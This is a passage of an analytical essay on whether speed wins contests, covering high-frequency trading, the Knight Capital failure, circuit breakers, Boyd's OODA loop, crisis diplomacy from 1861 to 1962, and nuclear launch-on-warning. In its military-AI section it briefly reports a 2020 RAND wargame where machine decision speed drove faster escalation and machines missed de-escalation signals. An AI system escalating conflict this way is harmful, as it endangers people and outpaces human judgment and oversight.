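A more informative test would remove the fastest firms' advantage for a while and leave everything else unchanged. Bad weather did roughly this in 2011 and 2012. Futures on share indexes trade in Chicago, and their prices tend to move slightly before those of related funds that trade near New York. A few firms sent prices between the two cities by microwave radio, which was about 30% faster than fibre-optic cable. Others couldn't easily join them, because the US communications regulator limited the number of licences. But heavy rain or snow disrupts microwaves, so during storms the firms had to use the cable or stop trading.

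In *Every cloud has a silver lining*, Shkilko and Sokolov (2016) compared readings from 83 weather stations along the route between Chicago and New York with trading in 100 funds. During the heaviest rain and snow, the price impact of trades fell by about 7%. Price impact is how far the price moves against the market maker after a trade, so market makers were losing less to better-informed traders. Spreads narrowed and prices became less volatile. In the version published in 2020, they report that trading costs fell by up to 5.2%. New York prices also took two milliseconds longer to react to Chicago, exactly how much longer a signal takes by cable than by microwave.

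Bad weather might also have affected traders' moods. To check this, the researchers looked only at rain and snow in Ohio, which all the microwave routes crossed but where few financial firms were based. The results were similar. The weather did not affect trading costs in Chicago, which makes sense because the important news was travelling away from Chicago.

In the winter of 2012–13, one company that transmitted prices by microwave began selling them to anyone for a small fee, and others soon followed. After that, rain and snow no longer affected trading costs. Across the 100 funds, trading costs were lower and trading volume was higher in the three months from February 2013 than in the three months before December 2012. This comparison is weaker than the one based on weather, because something else may have changed over the same months.

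Trading became cheaper both when the fastest firms slowed down and when the rest caught up. Information reached New York later in the first case and reached most traders sooner in the second, so the harm seems to have come from the difference in speed between traders and to have had little to do with the quality of their judgement.

Harts, who headed a lobby group for high-frequency traders, argued that the study showed the benefits of spreading fast technology widely. The evidence from 2013 supports him, but firms that lose one advantage have a reason to buy another. Aquilina and colleagues note that by 2021 the press was reporting dedicated satellite links between financial centres.

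### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Fast trading can also hurt the firm that does it if a program makes mistakes faster than people can correct them. On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, lost more than $460 million because of a fault that lasted about 45 minutes. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the SEC, the US market regulator, explains what went wrong.

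Knight's software divided customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. It still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 Knight moved the code that told Power Peg when an order was complete, and never tested whether the function still worked. In July 2012 Knight prepared for a New York Stock Exchange programme by installing new code, which reused the setting that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician failed to install the new code on one of Knight's eight servers, and nobody checked the work.

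At 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, one of Knight's systems began sending staff emails that mentioned the error "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, staff generally didn't read them when they arrived, and nobody acted on the warning.

After the market opened, the eighth server kept sending orders for customers whose orders were already complete. Knight's software turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, or about 1,500 a second. Knight accumulated about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. Its trading also moved market prices. In 37 of the 154 stocks, the price moved by over 10% while Knight accounted for more than half the trading.

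Senior staff soon noticed the huge positions but couldn't quickly tell where they came from. Their monitoring screen did not show the firm's limits or raise an alarm, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. The software kept trading while staff looked for the fault. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which activated Power Peg on those as well.

The staff had reason to suspect the new code, and with more time they might have realised that it was missing from one server. But Knight lost about $10 million for each minute that the software ran, and would have lost much less if the staff had disconnected it from the market before investigating further. The SEC found that Knight had no clear guidance on when to do this. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it did not stop new orders. An automatic cut-off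 could have stopped them before anyone understood the fault.

Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the case without admitting or denying the findings (SEC, 2013). Budish, Cramton and Shim argued in a letter to another US regulator that batch auctions would remove the incentive to make code less robust for the sake of speed. That may be true of firms that race over microseconds, but the SEC in its order attributed Knight's loss to poor checks and missing limits, which auctions alone would not have fixed.

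### Circuit breakers and speed bumps

Circuit breakers are similar cut-offs that halt trading in a single security or a whole market when prices move too far. Vereckey writes in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* that US stock markets introduced them after the crash of October 1987.

A five-second trading halt may have helped end the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010. According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, a fund manager's program sold about 35,000 share-index futures contracts in 13 minutes, while buyers withdrew. At 2:45:28 p.m. the Chicago exchange's software paused trading in these futures. After the pause, prices stabilised and began to recover, even though the program kept selling until 2:51.

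Misunderstood Finance's *SEC CFTC issues report on May 6 2010* (2010) quotes the regulators' explanation that a pause lets algorithms reset and people reconsider their strategies. The pause lasted five seconds, which is a long time for a trading program but hardly enough for a person to find out what is happening. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that an advisory committee thought the pause had worked well but warned that it might be too short after major news. The recovery is a single case, and we can't know whether the selling would have eased without the pause.

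Circuit breakers may also encourage the panic they are meant to stop. Investors who expect a halt may hurry to sell before it starts, which pushes prices towards the threshold. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) shows in a mathematical model how this "magnet effect" can arise, and its data support the model's predictions. But *Is There a Magnet Effect of Rule-Based Circuit Breakers* (Clapham, 2018) studied 3,271 short trading interruptions on two European exchanges and found no such effect. Instead, trading gradually slowed as an interruption approached.

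The length of the halt may partly explain the difference. An investor who may be unable to sell until the next day has more reason to rush than one who faces a short interruption. In January 2016, China introduced a 15-minute halt after a 5% move in its main share index, and closed the market for the rest of the day after a 7% move. The index reached both thresholds on two of the first four trading days, and the authorities then suspended the rule. Kim, Suardi and Zhao conclude in *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* that the halts delayed price discovery and contributed to volatility. Researchers disagree, however, about whether there was a magnet effect in China.

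Speed bumps are much shorter and are meant to protect offers from fast traders, not to give people time to think. The US exchange IEX delays all incoming orders by 350 microseconds, but it can update the prices of some offers in its book without the delay, so it can correct them before a fast trader's order arrives. If the delay applied equally to everything, the fastest trader would still arrive first.

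Much of the research on such delays is theoretical and gives no simple answer. *How Much Screening Buys a Second?* describes a model by Brolley and Cimon in which a delay on one exchange concentrates better-informed traders on a faster one. Investors on the faster exchange might then pay more, so the delay could shift some of the cost instead of removing it. In a model by Menkveld and Zoican, a faster exchange lets market makers correct stale offers sooner, and it widens the spread only if news arrives often compared with orders from ordinary investors. By that reasoning, a delay is more likely to help in markets with frequent news.

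## The OODA loop and the claim that the faster side wins

Many military officers believe that the faster side in a war tends to win, and they usually explain why with the OODA loop, a model of conflict as repeated observing, orienting, deciding and acting. Speed decides a trading race because every fast trader already knows what to do, but in a war each side must also work out what is happening.

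### Where the idea came from

John Boyd developed the OODA loop. He was a US Air Force fighter pilot who flew in Korea at the end of the war, taught air combat and helped design the F-15 and F-16. After retiring in 1975, he presented his ideas in slide briefings, which he revised for years and never formally published. An Air Force press later issued the 1987 version as a book.

Boyd (2018) wrote in *A Discourse on Winning and Losing* that, to win, "we should operate at a faster tempo or rhythm than our adversaries". He thought it would be better still to get inside the adversary's cycle of observation, orientation, decision and action. This would confuse adversaries because their picture of events would no longer match the events themselves. On another slide, he wrote that the aim is to "compress own time and stretch-out adversary time".

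The usual story is that Boyd got the idea by asking why American F-86 fighters did so well against MiG-15s over Korea (INFORMS, 2010). *A New Conception of War* (Brown, 2018) quotes notes in which Boyd denied this. Writing in the margins of a critique by the Army historian Roger Spiller, he traced the loop to flight tests of the YF-16 and YF-17, two prototypes of a light fighter. The tests suggested that a pilot has an advantage if his aircraft can lose and regain energy faster than an opponent's while turning more tightly. Boyd then saw the F-86 as an earlier example. Its bubble canopy gave pilots a better view, and its hydraulic controls let them switch manoeuvres sooner.

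### The four steps and the later diagram

In the simple version of the loop, a pilot sees an enemy aircraft start to turn (observe), works out what the turn means (orient), chooses a manoeuvre (decide) and moves the controls (act). The pilot then looks again, which restarts the loop. Observing covers collecting and delivering information, while orienting and deciding take up the deliberation time.

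Boyd first drew the loop in 1995, two years before he died. His diagram is more complicated than a circle, with orientation at its centre. Orientation combines new information with experience, cultural traditions and genetic heritage. Boyd labelled a decision a "hypothesis" and an action a "test", and feedback from both returns to observation. Another arrow runs directly from orientation to observation, because what people already understand affects what they look for. A third route runs directly from orientation to action, because people can act without a separate decision, much as Klein's fire commanders do when they recognise a situation.

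Boyd's essay "Destruction and Creation" helps explain why he gave orientation this place. In Brown's account, Boyd believed that people drift further from reality if they keep refining one picture of the world without breaking it up and rebuilding it from new observations, so going round the loop faster would not help them.

### How the loop entered Marine Corps doctrine

After Vietnam, US Marine officers wanted a way to beat larger forces. In 1980 the civilian writer William Lind told them in the *Marine Corps Gazette* that the side that consistently goes through the cycle of observing, deciding and acting faster is likely to win any conflict. Brown points out that Lind left out orientation, which Boyd considered the most important step.

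General Alfred Gray, who headed the U.S. Marine Corps from the late 1980s, had Captain John Schmitt write a short manual on how Marines should fight. Schmitt worked from Boyd's slides and regularly spoke to him by phone. The manual, *Warfighting*, came out in 1989, and Boyd commented on drafts of the 1997 revision. *Warfighting* now sets the goal of "a pace that the enemy cannot maintain", so that the enemy reacts later and later until events overtake it.

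Other Marine Corps manuals make the claim about speed more directly. *Creating Effective Command and Control* quotes the 1989 text's claim that whoever makes and carries out decisions consistently faster gains a "tremendous, often decisive advantage". *Command and Control Theory* describes this advantage as ever-increasing. *Being Faster* compares it to that of a basketball team that scores on a fast break, steals the ball and scores again, until its opponents lose their composure and start making mistakes.

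Besides urging speed, the U.S. Marine Corps' *Command and Control* warns that too much information is as bad as too little, and that older information goes out of date while a commander gathers more. *Warfighting* tells junior commanders to decide on the spot instead of reporting to their superiors and waiting for an answer. This saves time mainly by removing the wait, as the fast computer firms in Eisenhardt's study seem to have done, so it need not leave anyone less time to think.

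### How an opponent falls behind

In an invented example, Blue moves its guns every two hours, and Red needs three hours to find them, plan a strike and carry it out. Every strike hits an empty field because Red's information is out of date. If Blue moved only every four hours, each position would be open to attack for an hour. But moving every hour would make Blue no safer than moving every two, because Blue only needs to move before Red can strike.

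Blue's advantage keeps growing only if Red lets a backlog build up or, like the basketball players, loses its composure. If Red works through Blue's positions in order, its fourth strike comes 6 hours after Blue arrived at the targeted position, and its eighth comes 10 hours after. If Red drops its old reports and always starts on the newest, its strikes come only 3 or 4 hours after Blue's arrival. They still miss, but Red stops falling further behind.

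### Whether Boyd meant speed

Osinga (2007), in *Science, Strategy and War*, argues that people who treat the loop as a race to decide miss most of Boyd's meaning. He describes Boyd's main theme, in passages quoted in TaoSecurity's *Not So Fast! Boyd OODA Looping Is More Than Speed*, as the ability to learn and adapt while denying that ability to the enemy. A force can react quickly and still be caught off guard every time if it never improves its understanding of its opponent. Osinga also thinks relative tempo and changes of rhythm matter more than absolute speed.

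However, Osinga concedes that the popular reading is "not incorrect", because Boyd often suggested it himself. Cavanaugh (2021), in *The Weakness of OODA*, dismisses the defense that critics misunderstand Boyd, arguing that Boyd should have written clearly if he wanted readers to understand him. Osinga's reading fits the 1995 diagram better, but the popular reading is closer to what many Marines learned. The Marine Corps Association's *Cultivating Intuitive Decisionmaking*, for example, credits Boyd with showing that the leader who completes the cycle quickest gains a potentially decisive advantage.

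### Timing

Alastair Luft, a Canadian officer, argues in The Strategy Bridge's *The OODA Loop and the Half-Beat* that acting at the right moment matters more than acting sooner. He takes the idea of a half-beat from the martial artist Bruce Lee. A boxer who throws a jab and then a cross is most exposed between the two punches, so that is when to hit back. One way to create such a moment is to fight slowly until the opponent adapts to the pace, and then speed up.

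Luft's modern example is the September 2019 drone attack that briefly halved Saudi Aramco's oil production capacity, shortly before the company first sold shares to the public. He suggests the timing may have mattered more than the damage. This is hard to establish from one case, since many things affect the price of a share sale.

Boyd's supporters can reply that he never ignored timing. Grant Hammond, who edited Boyd's briefings, explains that what Boyd meant by "rapidity" included knowing when to slow down. Speed also makes good timing easier. A boxer who can land a punch in a quarter of a second has longer to judge whether an opening is real than one who needs half a second. That is a reason to be able to act fast, but the boxer may still do best by using the ability rarely.

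### Duels, campaigns and politics

Cavanaugh, a US Army officer, accepts that the loop is useful in tactics but thinks it is a poor guide to strategy. The loop suits duels partly because the first hit can end the fight. Suppose Blue fires every two minutes and hits half the time, while Red aims carefully, fires every five minutes and hits 90% of the time. Blue gets two shots before Red's first and wins about 77% of these duels, despite being much less accurate.

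A war rarely ends with the first strike, and a quick success can create new enemies. Cavanaugh notes that Napoleon's victories led other countries to ally against France. In 1991 a coalition led by the United States defeated Iraq's army in 100 hours, but he thinks few people would call the next three decades of Western efforts in Iraq a success. Autocracies can usually act before democracies do, yet North Korea does not get whatever it wants. Luft adds that General MacArthur's rush into North Korea in 1950 helped draw China into the war.

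Boyd made some of these points himself. According to Brown, Boyd thought the United States had concentrated on physical destruction in Vietnam and lost public support at home. He wanted strategies that would attract uncommitted third parties as well as defeat the enemy. This counters the charge that he thought only about dogfights, but it also weakens the claim that the faster side wins, because winning over third parties has little to do with who decides first.

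A large force also has no single loop to time. Daniels (2021) points out in *Speeding Up the OODA Loop with AI* that many people work through their own loops at different speeds and depend on one another. A headquarters might update its plan every hour while its fuel takes two days to arrive. It is unclear which of these times to compare with the enemy's.

### A theory that can explain any result

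Boyd applied his ideas to the German invasion of France, Israel's 1976 raid to free hostages at Entebbe airport, guerrilla warfare and much else. This breadth makes the theory hard to refute. Supporters can credit tempo when the faster side wins and blame poor orientation when it loses.

Boyd saw Germany's victory in 1940 as proof of what tempo could do, but he attributed its later defeat largely to Hitler's distrust of his generals and to an ideology that drove potential supporters to the Allies. Both explanations may be right, but the victory is only weak evidence for the theory if the defeat doesn't count against it.

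The strategist Colin Gray ranked Boyd among the outstanding theorists of his century, but in a passage quoted in Commoncog's *Much Ado About the OODA Loop*, he wrote that the loop only "allegedly" contains a universal logic of conflict. According to a review in Strategic Studies Quarterly, Stephen Robinson's *The Blind Strategist* (2021) argues that Boyd's historical research was flawed and his conclusions poor. Spiller also suspected Boyd of choosing historical cases to fit the loop. Boyd rejected this and said that the loop had only been his starting point.

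A broad model can still be useful as a list of places where a force loses time. It also becomes testable once someone states in advance whose cycle to measure and what result to expect. In the example of Blue's guns, the prediction is that moving more often than every three hours brings no further benefit, which an exercise could disprove.

### Deciding faster than results arrive

Luft and Daniels both warn that a side can go through its OODA loop so fast that it loses touch with its opponent. For example, it may start correcting an action before it can see the effects of its last correction.

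Suppose a gun fires once a minute at a stationary target, and its shells land 100 metres short. The observer's corrections take three minutes to affect where the shells land. The table shows how far from the target the shells land, with minus for short and plus for long.

| Observer's habit | Start | 3 min | 5 min | 7 min | 10 min | 14 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrects the full error every minute | −100 | 0 | +200 | +100 | −400 | +700 |
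| Corrects a fifth of the error every minute | −100 | −80 | −40 | −12 | +3 | +2 |
| Corrects the full error every three minutes | −100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The observer who corrects the full error every minute orders 100 metres more range three times, because the first three shells all land 100 metres short. The first order was enough, so the other two send the shells 200 metres too far. The observer then overcorrects in the other direction, and the misses grow. The observer's own corrections cause all these later errors, without any action by the enemy.

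Waiting prevents this, and so do smaller corrections, much as a shop manager with daily sales figures should react less to each one. But the best solution is to look every minute and keep track of the corrections that have not yet taken effect. An observer who does this is also on target after three minutes. If the target then moves at minute 4, this observer sees the change at once and is back on target at minute 7. The observer who checks every three minutes notices at minute 6 and is back on target at minute 9. Fast observation helps here because the observer understands what the shells' positions mean.

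A defender of Boyd could object that the hasty observer isn't completing the loop faster, because in Boyd's diagram the results of an action return to observation. That seems right, but then the wait for results limits how much quick decisions can shorten the loop. If results take three minutes to appear, a commander who decides in one second instead of ten has hardly shortened it.

### Evidence from combat and exercises

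The air war over Korea is the best-known evidence for the theory. Hammond puts American pilots' kill ratio against MiGs at 10 to 1 in Korea and close to 1 to 1 in Vietnam. The Korean figure relies on American claims, and later comparisons with Soviet records have produced much lower ratios.

Even an accurate ratio would not isolate the effect of decision speed. INFORMS reports that differences in armament, speed, manoeuvrability and training could not account for the F-86's success. Boyd's explanation may be right, but the success could also be due to something nobody measured, such as which pilots chose when to fight. By Vietnam, the aircraft, weapons and opponents had all changed, and Hammond notes that American air-to-air missiles performed much worse than promised.

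Boyd's own flying shows how hard it is to separate speed from skill. As an instructor, he had a standing bet of $40 that he could outmanoeuvre any pilot within 40 seconds, and he never lost. He was faster than the others largely because he was more skilled, so we can't infer from the bet how a pilot who was faster but no more skilled would have done.

As an example, the fall of France has the same weakness. Brown draws on the historian Julian Jackson, who describes French commanders in a kind of fog as the Germans kept up the pressure. German officers led from the front and could act without asking permission, while French officers waited in command posts for a fuller picture. But the Germans also attacked through a forest that the French thought impassable, and much of the French army consisted of conscripts and reservists. Surprise, training and delegation all helped the faster side.

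Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, writes in his foreword to Brown's book that manoeuvre warfare proved its value in many war games and field exercises in the 1980s. He took part in that effort and supported it. Units that fought this way differed from others in more than speed, since they also delegated decisions and looked for weak points to attack.

An experiment could separate these things by randomly assigning equally trained staffs either one hour or six to plan against the same opponent, who would keep moving in the meantime. Researchers could also use real-time strategy games, because both players act at once and the computer can record every command. Comparing fast players with slow ones would have the same problem as Boyd's bet, since practice improves both speed and judgement. Delaying one player's commands by a fixed amount would be a fairer test.

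Studies of other contests answer only part of the question. The storms between Chicago and New York slowed some traders without changing their skill, but those traders needed little judgement to exploit a price change. Grandmasters need a great deal of judgement, but chess players take turns, so thinking faster never gives a player an extra move. In Boyd's theory, extra moves are the main benefit of speed.

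### The argument for military AI

Despite this thin evidence, people often use the loop to argue for giving AI a larger role in war. *Colonel John Boyd's Thoughts on Disruption* describes it as the basis of the US military's planned system of joint all-domain command and control, which is meant to connect land, sea, air, space and cyber forces. Supporters expect AI to sort through far more sensor data than people can and help commanders act before the enemy does. Daniels cites people who think machines may one day make lethal decisions much faster than any person could.

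The main objection is that AI speeds up observing far more than orienting. Suppose a headquarters takes 60 minutes to collect and sort its information, 90 to understand it, 20 to decide and 40 to act, or 210 in all. If AI cuts the first step to 5 minutes, the whole cycle still takes 155 minutes, about a quarter less. If a superior expects the new system to halve the cycle, the staff must cut another 50 minutes. Cutting them all from orientation would leave only 40 minutes to understand the situation. The staff may also have more to understand, because, as Daniels warns, analysis tools can produce information of little value that people must still go through.

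Daniels also doubted that AI could do the orienting. He wrote that it recognised images poorly outside familiar conditions and that people often could not tell why a system had reached its conclusion. This part of his objection is weaker now, because AI has improved greatly since 2021 and can interpret reports and images as well as collect them. But an officer who must approve an action still needs time to judge the machine's interpretation, and an enemy can feed false information to the sensors. Daniels therefore thought that maintenance and logistics, where good data exist and no enemy is tampering with them, were better places to start.

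He also cites a 2020 wargame by the research organisation RAND in which the speed of machine decisions led to quicker escalation. The machines struggled to respond as people might when the other side signalled that it wanted to de-escalate.

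## Crises between states

Governments rushed one another into escalation long before machines took part in wargames. One side's haste often shortens the other side's time to decide. If one army starts to mobilise, the opposing general staff falls further behind each day it waits, and when it mobilises too, the first army has a new reason to hurry. The harm can be far greater than in trading, where a firm that loses a race loses a few pounds to a rival, because two governments that rush each other can end up in a war that neither wanted.

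### News by ship and by telegraph

On 8 November 1861, during the American Civil War, a US Navy captain stopped the British mail ship *Trent* near Cuba and seized two Confederate envoys. Many Americans celebrated. The first telegraph cable across the Atlantic had failed in 1858 after a few weeks, so the news travelled by ship and did not reach London until 27 November. Many in Britain then called for war.

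The British cabinet drafted a stern demand for the envoys' release. Prince Albert, Queen Victoria's husband, suggested changes that let the Americans say the captain had acted without orders. The demand reached Washington on the night of 18 December. The British minister there described it informally to the secretary of state but waited until 23 December to present it. This gave the Americans more time, because the seven days allowed for a reply began only when he presented it. Lincoln's cabinet met on Christmas Day and agreed on 26 December to give up the envoys. News of the decision reached London on 8 January, two months after the seizure.

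The historian David Paull Nickles examines the affair in *Under the Wire* (2003), a study of how the telegraph changed diplomacy. He argues that slow communication gave tempers time to cool, and that the telegraph sped up later crises and left diplomats less time to reflect. But slow news also did harm in 1861. On 30 November the secretary of state wrote to the American minister in London that the captain had acted without instructions. The British government learned this on 19 December, nearly three weeks after sending its demand, and by then it was shipping thousands of troops to Canada. A working cable could have delivered this reassurance as quickly as the angry messages.

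In July 1914 governments could exchange telegrams within hours. This made short deadlines practical, but governments chose how much time to allow. Austria-Hungary took almost four weeks after the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand to prepare its demands, then gave Serbia 48 hours to accept them. On 31 July Germany gave Russia 12 hours to stop mobilising.

War plans added to the hurry in July 1914. Germany planned to defeat France in about six weeks, before Russia's slower army was ready, so each day of Russian mobilisation used up part of Germany's head start. Russian generals knew their army was slow and pressed the tsar to begin early. Each side could give a sensible military reason for acting first, and that reason grew stronger as the other side prepared for war.

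Fast messages also slowed the crisis at times. On the evening of 29 July, a telegram from the German emperor led the tsar to cancel a general mobilisation, although his advisers persuaded him to order it again the next day. Some important information still travelled slowly. Serbia delivered its conciliatory reply on the evening of 25 July, but the German emperor read it only on the morning of 28 July. He thought it removed every reason for war, but Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia by telegram within hours.

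### What the leaders of 1914 wrote

In *Crisis, Escalation, War* (1972), the political scientist Ole Holsti tried to measure how the pressure affected leaders. He analysed documents they wrote in Vienna, Berlin, St Petersburg, Paris and London between late June and early August 1914. Coders recorded expressions of stress, references to time and statements about the choices available to each side.

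As stress rose, governments sent more messages and leaders wrote more about how little time they had. They increasingly said their own governments had no choice, while assuming that their opponents could still back down. If both sides think this way, each will wait for a concession that the other believes it can't make.

The documents are weaker evidence about the leaders' private thoughts, because a government that wants to shift blame for a war has good reason to write that it has no choice. Some options did disappear once armies were moving. Stress, time pressure and message traffic rose together, so Holsti could not separate their effects.

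### Thirteen days in 1962

The Cuban missile crisis shows more clearly what extra days can do, because President Kennedy secretly recorded many of the discussions. An American spy plane photographed Soviet missile sites in Cuba on 14 October 1962, and Kennedy heard about them on the morning of 16 October. He kept the discovery secret from the Soviet government for six days, which gave his advisers time to argue before either side committed itself in public.

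On the first day, the discussion was mostly about air strikes, and Kennedy said that the United States would certainly take out the missiles. Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, raised the idea of a naval blockade that evening. Over the next few days, several advisers switched from favouring a strike to favouring a blockade, although McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, came to favour a strike. On 21 October, an air force general told Kennedy that even a large attack might not destroy every missile. Kennedy announced the blockade the next evening.

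In a television interview that December, Kennedy said that he and his advisers would probably have chosen less prudently if they had been forced to act within the first 24 hours. His brother Robert, the attorney general, made the same point in his memoir *Thirteen Days* and thought a rushed choice would have carried far greater risks. Both men were describing their own success, but the recordings support their account of which way opinion moved.

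Later evidence also suggests that an attack would have been more dangerous than the advisers thought. They believed there were about 10,000 Soviet troops in Cuba, but there were about 40,000, equipped with short-range nuclear weapons that the US government did not know about. The advisers did not discover this by deliberating longer, but the extra time let them notice other problems with a strike.

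Some of the missiles were not yet ready to fire, and the press had not published the story, so waiting a few days did fairly little harm. In the earlier model, this means the harm from each minute of delay was low. It would have been much higher if the photographs had shown crews preparing to launch.

### Slow messages and the hotline

Time to think helped Kennedy, but slow communication with Moscow was dangerous. On 26 October Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, sent a long letter that pointed towards a settlement. The text took about 12 hours to reach Washington from the US embassy in Moscow. The next morning, before Kennedy had answered, Moscow radio broadcast a second letter with an extra demand. Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, later recalled that a bicycle messenger collected his coded telegrams and that he could only hope the young man would go straight to the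 telegraph office.

Messages to forces at sea were even less reliable. The US Navy told Moscow that it would drop small explosive charges to signal submarines to surface, but Soviet submarine commanders later said that they never received this warning. One of them was out of contact with Moscow and had a nuclear torpedo aboard. He may have considered using it when the charges went off, although his crew's accounts differ. The warning Moscow had received would have helped if it had reached the submarines in time.

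On 28 October 1962, Khrushchev had his agreement to withdraw the missiles from Cuba read out on the radio because the usual diplomatic channels were too slow. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a direct link in June 1963, and it opened that August.

The hotline between Washington and Moscow was a pair of teleprinter connections. Each side wrote in its own language and the other translated the text, which avoided mistakes by an interpreter working at conversational speed. Messages arrived faster, but leaders could still read them with advisers before replying. During the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967, Washington used the link to explain why American aircraft were flying towards a US ship that Israel had attacked, so that Moscow would not mistake the flight for intervention.

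### The minutes of a nuclear warning

A hotline cannot add much time for a decision once missiles appear to be in flight. A land-based missile takes about half an hour to travel between Russia and the United States. The United States can launch its own land-based missiles in that time, before the incoming ones destroy them in their silos. Military planners call this launch under attack, or launch on warning when it relies on sensor reports alone.

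The US president can consult advisers before ordering the use of nuclear weapons but doesn't need anyone's agreement. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) traces this sole authority to a policy that the National Security Council adopted in 1948.

Stages other than the president's decision take up most of the half-hour. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a group that works to reduce nuclear risks, puts the launch process at two minutes for land-based missiles and twelve for those on submarines. That leaves at most 28 or 18 minutes for early-warning crews to identify the attack, commanders to reach and brief the president, and the president to decide. A 1975 report by Project RAND allowed more time after the president's decision, estimating that missiles would reach a high altitude about seven minutes later, according to the National Security Archive (2019).

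Experts disagree about how much of this time the president would get. Lewis estimates two or three minutes at best in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, told The Japan Times (2017) that the president would have at most ten. The difference depends largely on how long it takes to rule out a false alarm and get the president to a phone, which nobody has measured in a real attack. Missiles from a submarine close to the coast could arrive much sooner.

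Early warning has also made nuclear forces safer in one way. For years the United States kept armed bombers in the air so that an attack could not destroy them all on the ground. In January 1968, one carrying four hydrogen bombs crashed near Thule, Greenland. After the accident, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists (2016), the United States could keep its bombers ready on runways instead because radars gave at least 15 minutes' warning. But the same warning system made it possible to plan to launch missiles within minutes.

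### How much one alarm proves

How long a president should wait depends on how much an alarm reveals, which Bayes' rule lets us calculate. The rule multiplies the odds of an event before the evidence arrives by how much more likely the evidence is if the event is real. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a real attack has prior odds of 1 to 9,999. A sensor detects 99% of real attacks and gives a false alarm 1% of the time when there is none. An alarm is then 99 times as likely during an attack as at other times:

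odds after one alarm = (1 / 9,999) × (0.99 / 0.01) = 1 / 101

If the chance of an attack is 1 in 10,000 and a warning sensor is right 99% of the time, an alarm raises the chance to about 1%. False alarms outnumber real ones because occasions without an attack are so much more common. Each alarm multiplies the odds of an attack by 99, so a second alarm from an independent, equally accurate sensor raises the chance to about 50%. If the second sensor stays silent, the chance falls back to 1 in 10,000.

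The table shows what waiting for confirmation buys. It assumes that a government launches as soon as it has the required number of alarms.

| Independent alarms required | Chance that the attack is real | Mistaken launches in 9,999 occasions without an attack | Chance of launching if the attack is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1% | 100 | 99% |
| Two | 50% | 1 | 98% |
| Three | 99% | 0.01 | 97% |

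Each further confirmation prevents 99% of the remaining mistaken launches but reduces the chance of responding to a real attack by about one percentage point. It also takes time. If a satellite detects a launch after one minute and a radar can confirm it only after 15, half the warning time is gone before the second alarm.

A second sensor's alarm is strong evidence of an attack only if the two sensors' errors are independent. Suppose that when one sensor gives a false alarm, the other does so half the time because both rely on the same computer. The second alarm then less than doubles the odds of an attack, and the chance of one is still only about 2%.

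The starting odds also matter. In a severe crisis, a government might put the chance of an attack at 1 in 100. One alarm would then raise it to 50%, and two would raise it to 99%. A government can reasonably take the same signal more seriously in a crisis, but a technical fault is also more dangerous then.

### How one side's speed shortens the other's time

The table also shows why a government can harm itself by building faster weapons. Suppose Blue's missiles take 30 minutes to reach Red. Red's satellite reports a launch after one minute, its radar confirms it after 15, and Red needs seven minutes to launch its own missiles. Red must therefore decide by minute 23, eight minutes after the radar confirmation.

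Blue then deploys missiles that arrive in 12 minutes. Red now has to decide by minute 5, before its radar can report anything. If Red responds by launching on the first alarm, the expected number of mistaken launches against Blue rises a hundredfold.

In the early 1980s, Soviet leaders worried that they would have too little time to decide how to respond to an attack. In late 1983 the United States began deploying Pershing II missiles in West Germany that could reach targets in the western Soviet Union in about ten minutes. A 1987 treaty banned this class of land-based missiles on both sides, which gave each government more time.

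Red can also put more of its missiles on submarines or mobile launchers, so that it can absorb an attack and still retaliate. Suppose that launching on a false alarm would be 50 times as bad as losing the land-based missiles to a real attack. Launching then makes sense only if the odds of a real attack are above 50 to 1. Two alarms in ordinary times leave the odds at about even, so Red should wait. The more of Red's force that would survive an attack, the less Red loses by waiting, and the more certain it should be that an attack is real before it launches.

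### False alarms in 1979, 1980 and 1983

On 9 November 1979, screens at several American command posts showed a large Soviet missile attack. Borger (2021) explains in *'15 minutes to save the world'* that the attack was a simulation on a training tape that someone had left in the warning system. Fighter aircraft took off, and so did the president's emergency command plane, without the president. Officers checked directly with the satellites and radars, which had detected nothing, and concluded within minutes that there was no attack. The screens at the different posts all showed the same false data, so their agreement confirmed nothing, but the radars were a separate source.

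On 3 June 1980 the screens again showed incoming missiles, but the numbers kept changing and differed between command posts. Bomber crews started their engines. Engineers traced the fault to a failed 46-cent computer chip that was putting 2s in place of zeros in routine test messages to the command posts. The inconsistent numbers helped officers recognise the error. A steady, plausible number would have been harder to dismiss.

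These alarms came as the United States was formalizing its option to launch nuclear weapons quickly. Records published by the National Security Archive show that the Carter and Reagan administrations wrote launch on warning and launch under attack into the nuclear war plan and official policy.

The best-known Soviet case happened on 26 September 1983, less than four weeks after a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner. A new satellite system reported one American missile and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, told his superiors that the alarm was false, although he was not certain. He reasoned that the United States would not start a war with only five missiles, and he distrusted the new system. Ground radars then found nothing. Investigators concluded that the satellites had registered sunlight reflected from clouds as the flames of missile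 engines.

Petrov used his knowledge of how an attack would probably begin, which the satellites could not supply. He applied something like Bayes' rule, since a warning of five missiles is less likely in a real first strike than in a malfunction. But his argument would fail against an enemy that began with a small attack on command centres. Petrov also had no authority to launch anything, and his superiors might have waited for the radars to confirm an attack even if he had reported it as real.

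In January 1995, Russian radar crews detected a rocket off Norway that resembled a missile from an American submarine, and President Boris Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase was reportedly switched on for the first time in an alert. The rocket had been launched to study the northern lights. Norway had told Russia about the launch weeks earlier, but the notice had not reached the radar crews.

### Correct data on the screens of the USS Vincennes

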